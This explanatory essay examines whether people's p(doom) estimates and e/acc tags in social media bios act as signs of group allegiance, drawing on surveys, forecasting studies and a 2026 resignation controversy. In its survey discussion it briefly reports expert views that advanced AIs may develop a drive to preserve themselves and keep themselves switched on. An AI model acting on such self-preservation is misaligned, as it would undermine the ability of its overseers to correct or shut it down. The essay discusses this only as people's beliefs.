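The fullest argument that p(doom) had become a sign of allegiance is Isaac King's essay of January 2024. King called the term a "shibboleth", a word that marks who belongs to a group, in this case people worried about AI. He wrote that people inside the group celebrated whenever somebody powerful said "p(doom)", while people outside it found the term easy to mock. Opponents answered with "doomer", a one-word insult that he expected to be more effective than any complicated philosophical argument. He argued that once the public thought of doomers as a single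 group, one bad argument from any of them would be enough to dismiss them all. People also disagreed about who counted as a doomer. One forum user, who took the word to mean someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, asked around at a party and heard several other definitions.

King thought group signals could make people feel at home in a community, but that the possible end of humanity was the worst subject for them, because someone who gives a high number to fit in is no longer trying to get the number right. He also pointed out that campaigners had persuaded the world to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously while mostly leaving explicit probabilities to academics. He advised naming the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and speaking plainly to everybody else, with sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

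Readers on the two forums where King posted the essay raised several objections. One argued that the belief shows which side a person is on far more than the term does, and that anybody who says there is a substantial chance of AI killing everyone will be mocked, whatever words they use. King replied that people react to short phrases more than to ideas, and gave the example of Republicans who accept drug legalisation when somebody argues for it in right-wing terms. He also pointed to people who reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities, and hoped that people could likewise worry about AI without accepting a label.

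The same reader doubted that plain language would help. People who are told that AI is risky can answer that all technologies are risky and everyone is still alive, and then somebody has to say how risky AI is. Another commenter recalled Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, defending p(doom) by saying that people would otherwise argue over a plain yes or no. This is a good point against King, because a number at least allows positions in between, while a badge only sorts people into those who wear it and those who don't.

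In a comparison with the Doomsday Clock, one commenter wrote that the clock worked because everyone understood it as a call for politicians to change course, and nobody had to accept it as a real probability. Someone who writes "p(doom) = 50%" in a bio may likewise want to alarm people, whether or not they have worked out the estimate or care about belonging to a group.

### Naming one's college

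The e/acc tag is more obviously a label. Santiago Cortés's essay offers an explanation of why people displayed it, quoting Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory and had discussed the tag on a podcast. Thelot compared it to naming one's college in a social media bio, saying that people want others to associate them with something larger that reflects well on them. Thelot said e/acc also gave technologists a "common enemy", the doomers.

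A p(doom) in a profile can be sincere and still be there mainly to associate the person with a side. Similarly, a college named in a bio is usually true, but the person chose to mention it rather than something else. Unlike where they studied, though, how dangerous they think AI is could change for many reasons.

Daniel Bashir, the machine learning engineer who had watched the tag spread, told Santiago Cortés that people who felt closely aligned with the movement identified very strongly as "builders" or founders. He doubted that so many labels would be useful in the long run. He said they might help sort viewpoints that roughly cluster, but people can also have opinions without calling themselves effective pragmatists.

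Other users took the tag as a claim of membership. In September 2023 one of them joked about challenging people to "name 10 e/acc forks", meaning variants of the movement, as a fan might quiz a stranger wearing a band's T-shirt. Someone who doubted a forecast would instead ask for the reasons behind it. But Santiago Cortés discusses only the tag and not p(doom) figures, which at least have the form of a prediction.

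### Bios as evidence of identity

Sociologists have tried to measure how much people use their bios to declare a side. *Using Twitter Bios to Measure Changes in Self-Identity* (Rogers and Jones, 2021) starts by distinguishing doing something from identifying with it. Someone who eats a plant-based diet but doesn't think of themselves as a vegetarian will find it easier to make an exception. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but doesn't identify with a camp should find it easier to change the number.

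From March 2015 Rogers and Jones collected a random 1% of public tweets and each author's bio, and kept the users with an American time zone and English as their language. By 2018 they had about 20 million users, 3.5 million of whom appeared in all four years. They then counted the users whose bios contained at least one word from a given list. One political list had 13 names of parties and ideologies, such as "Republican" and "socialist". Another had 13 terms that imply a political side, such as "feminist" and "MAGA". For comparison, they made similar lists for art, sport and religion.

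| Words in the bio | Users per 10,000 in 2015 | Users per 10,000 in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly political | 41 | 77 | +88% |
| Implicitly political | 33 | 86 | +161% |
| Art | 339 | 372 | +10% |
| Sport | 332 | 314 | −5% |
| Religion | 65 | 69 | +6% |

Rogers and Jones read 200 of the political bios and judged that 96% clearly used the keyword in a political sense. New users were more political than existing ones, but the 3.5 million people tracked over time also added political words. Rogers and Jones chose the word lists themselves, so part of the rise could come from people replacing an old slogan with a newer one that happened to be on a list. *Building the Ipseome* (2026) reports a similar trend abroad. In bios collected between 2012 and 2023, self-descriptions became more political in 30 of the 32 countries with enough data.

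By 2023, many people were using their bios to declare a side, and readers had reason to take "p(Doom) = 0" as such a declaration. Rogers and Jones's method cannot show that readers did so, because it counts words that mostly name groups or causes, whereas a number could be a forecast, a joke or a sign of allegiance. The method would also work poorly for anything rare. Rogers and Jones had about ten million bios for each year, so if one user in a million had written a p(doom), they would have found about ten.

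Rogers and Jones also found that the average user changed their bio only about once a year. A p(doom) that stays the same for months may therefore show only that its owner has not edited the page, so it is poor evidence of allegiance. They also suggest that people may prefer implicit signals to party names, because fellow members recognise them and outsiders are less likely to hold them against anyone. A pause button after a surname would work like this, since most people would not know it was about AI.

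Rogers and Jones were surprised to find hardly any partisan words in the bios of several dozen popular political figures. Such people may not need them because their side is already well known. The same could be true of well-known safety advocates, which is another possible reason why nobody has documented a p(doom) number in one of their bios. However, Andreessen added his number even though his views were also well known.

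### Do the figures cluster because beliefs do?

People who write "p(doom) = 0" next to "e/acc" may hold both opinions because one supports the other. Someone who thinks AI cannot threaten humanity has much less reason to want it slowed down. A person who reached both views independently would write the same bio as one who copied it from friends, so finding the number and the tag together is only weak evidence that the number is a sign of allegiance.

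*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that such views go together even in a survey that collected no personal information, where respondents had little reason to show off. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied, about two thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe, and to want advanced AI sooner. People in the opposite cluster expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

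The two clusters also differed in how well they knew research on AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

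Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research. The reverse is also possible, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was fairly weak, at −0.23. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People who spend months together on a fellowship may well influence each other, so even a private survey cannot rule out that they picked up their beliefs from a group.

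*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that people who debate AI in public really do disagree about what it will do. The study used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into chains of reasoning. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, and found that the speakers differed mainly over forecasts and over causes and effects. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. But podcast guests will give reasons for a view however they came to hold it, and the study makes no claim about their private reasoning.

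In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long argument would bring two such groups closer to agreement. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting. The participants read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Everyone estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

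The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, and some changed their estimates, which suggests that the disagreement was not simply tribal stubbornness. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants had in mind the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

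For both groups of participants, one of the most informative things to learn by 2030 would be whether their peers had changed their minds about the risk. The institute thinks this is probably because such a change would suggest surprising new evidence, but it could not rule out that participants wanted to conform.

So two camps can still disagree after weeks of serious argument, and neither a fixed number nor a matching tag is good evidence of allegiance. But shared beliefs only explain which number a person would give. Thelot's comparison with colleges better explains why anyone would put it in a bio. Both explanations probably apply to Andreessen, who had argued at length that the danger was imaginary and then announced this in his opponents' notation, beside the name of a movement.

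### When outsiders read the number

Readers can recognise such a figure as a sign of allegiance only if they know the groups. In September 2026 a p(doom) reached millions of people who did not. On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives", almost the same words King had recommended. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon in a post that gave his estimate as more than 10%.

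The number was familiar to people in the field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, points out that it was close to the 10% that machine learning researchers typically gave in a 2022 survey when asked about losing control of AI. Axios describes such estimates as a "probabilistic dialect". Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside thought of planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where almost nobody would accept such a risk. The writer Cal Newport found the replies by Hubinger and a colleague more shocking than the resignation, and Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay* treats them as a threat from the company.

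Hubinger attached an event and a deadline to his figure, which Andreessen did not, and many readers took it as a statement about the danger. It would also have been a poor guide to which side he was on. Hubinger and Coxon agreed that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon had just quit and was urging other researchers to think about what they were doing, while Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and wrote that the company was trying its best.

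King had expected outsiders to find explicit probabilities weird and to reject the people who used them. Some commentators did object to the number, but within about two days Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". It is hard to say how much of the reaction was due to the figure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, compares the audience for Coxon's post with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024. One difference was Hubinger's support. Another was that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, so they were more receptive to a warning about AI.

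Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which repetition makes a claim seem more and more plausible. This can happen with true claims as well as false ones, so the size of the audience is no evidence for or against Hubinger's estimate.

No known report describes p(doom) figures returning to profiles during the controversy. Axios, Nolan and Lichtenberg all quote posts, and none mentions a number in a bio or display name. Anyone who wanted to be heard had good reason to prefer a post, which has room for a deadline and an explanation and can reach people who would never open the writer's profile.
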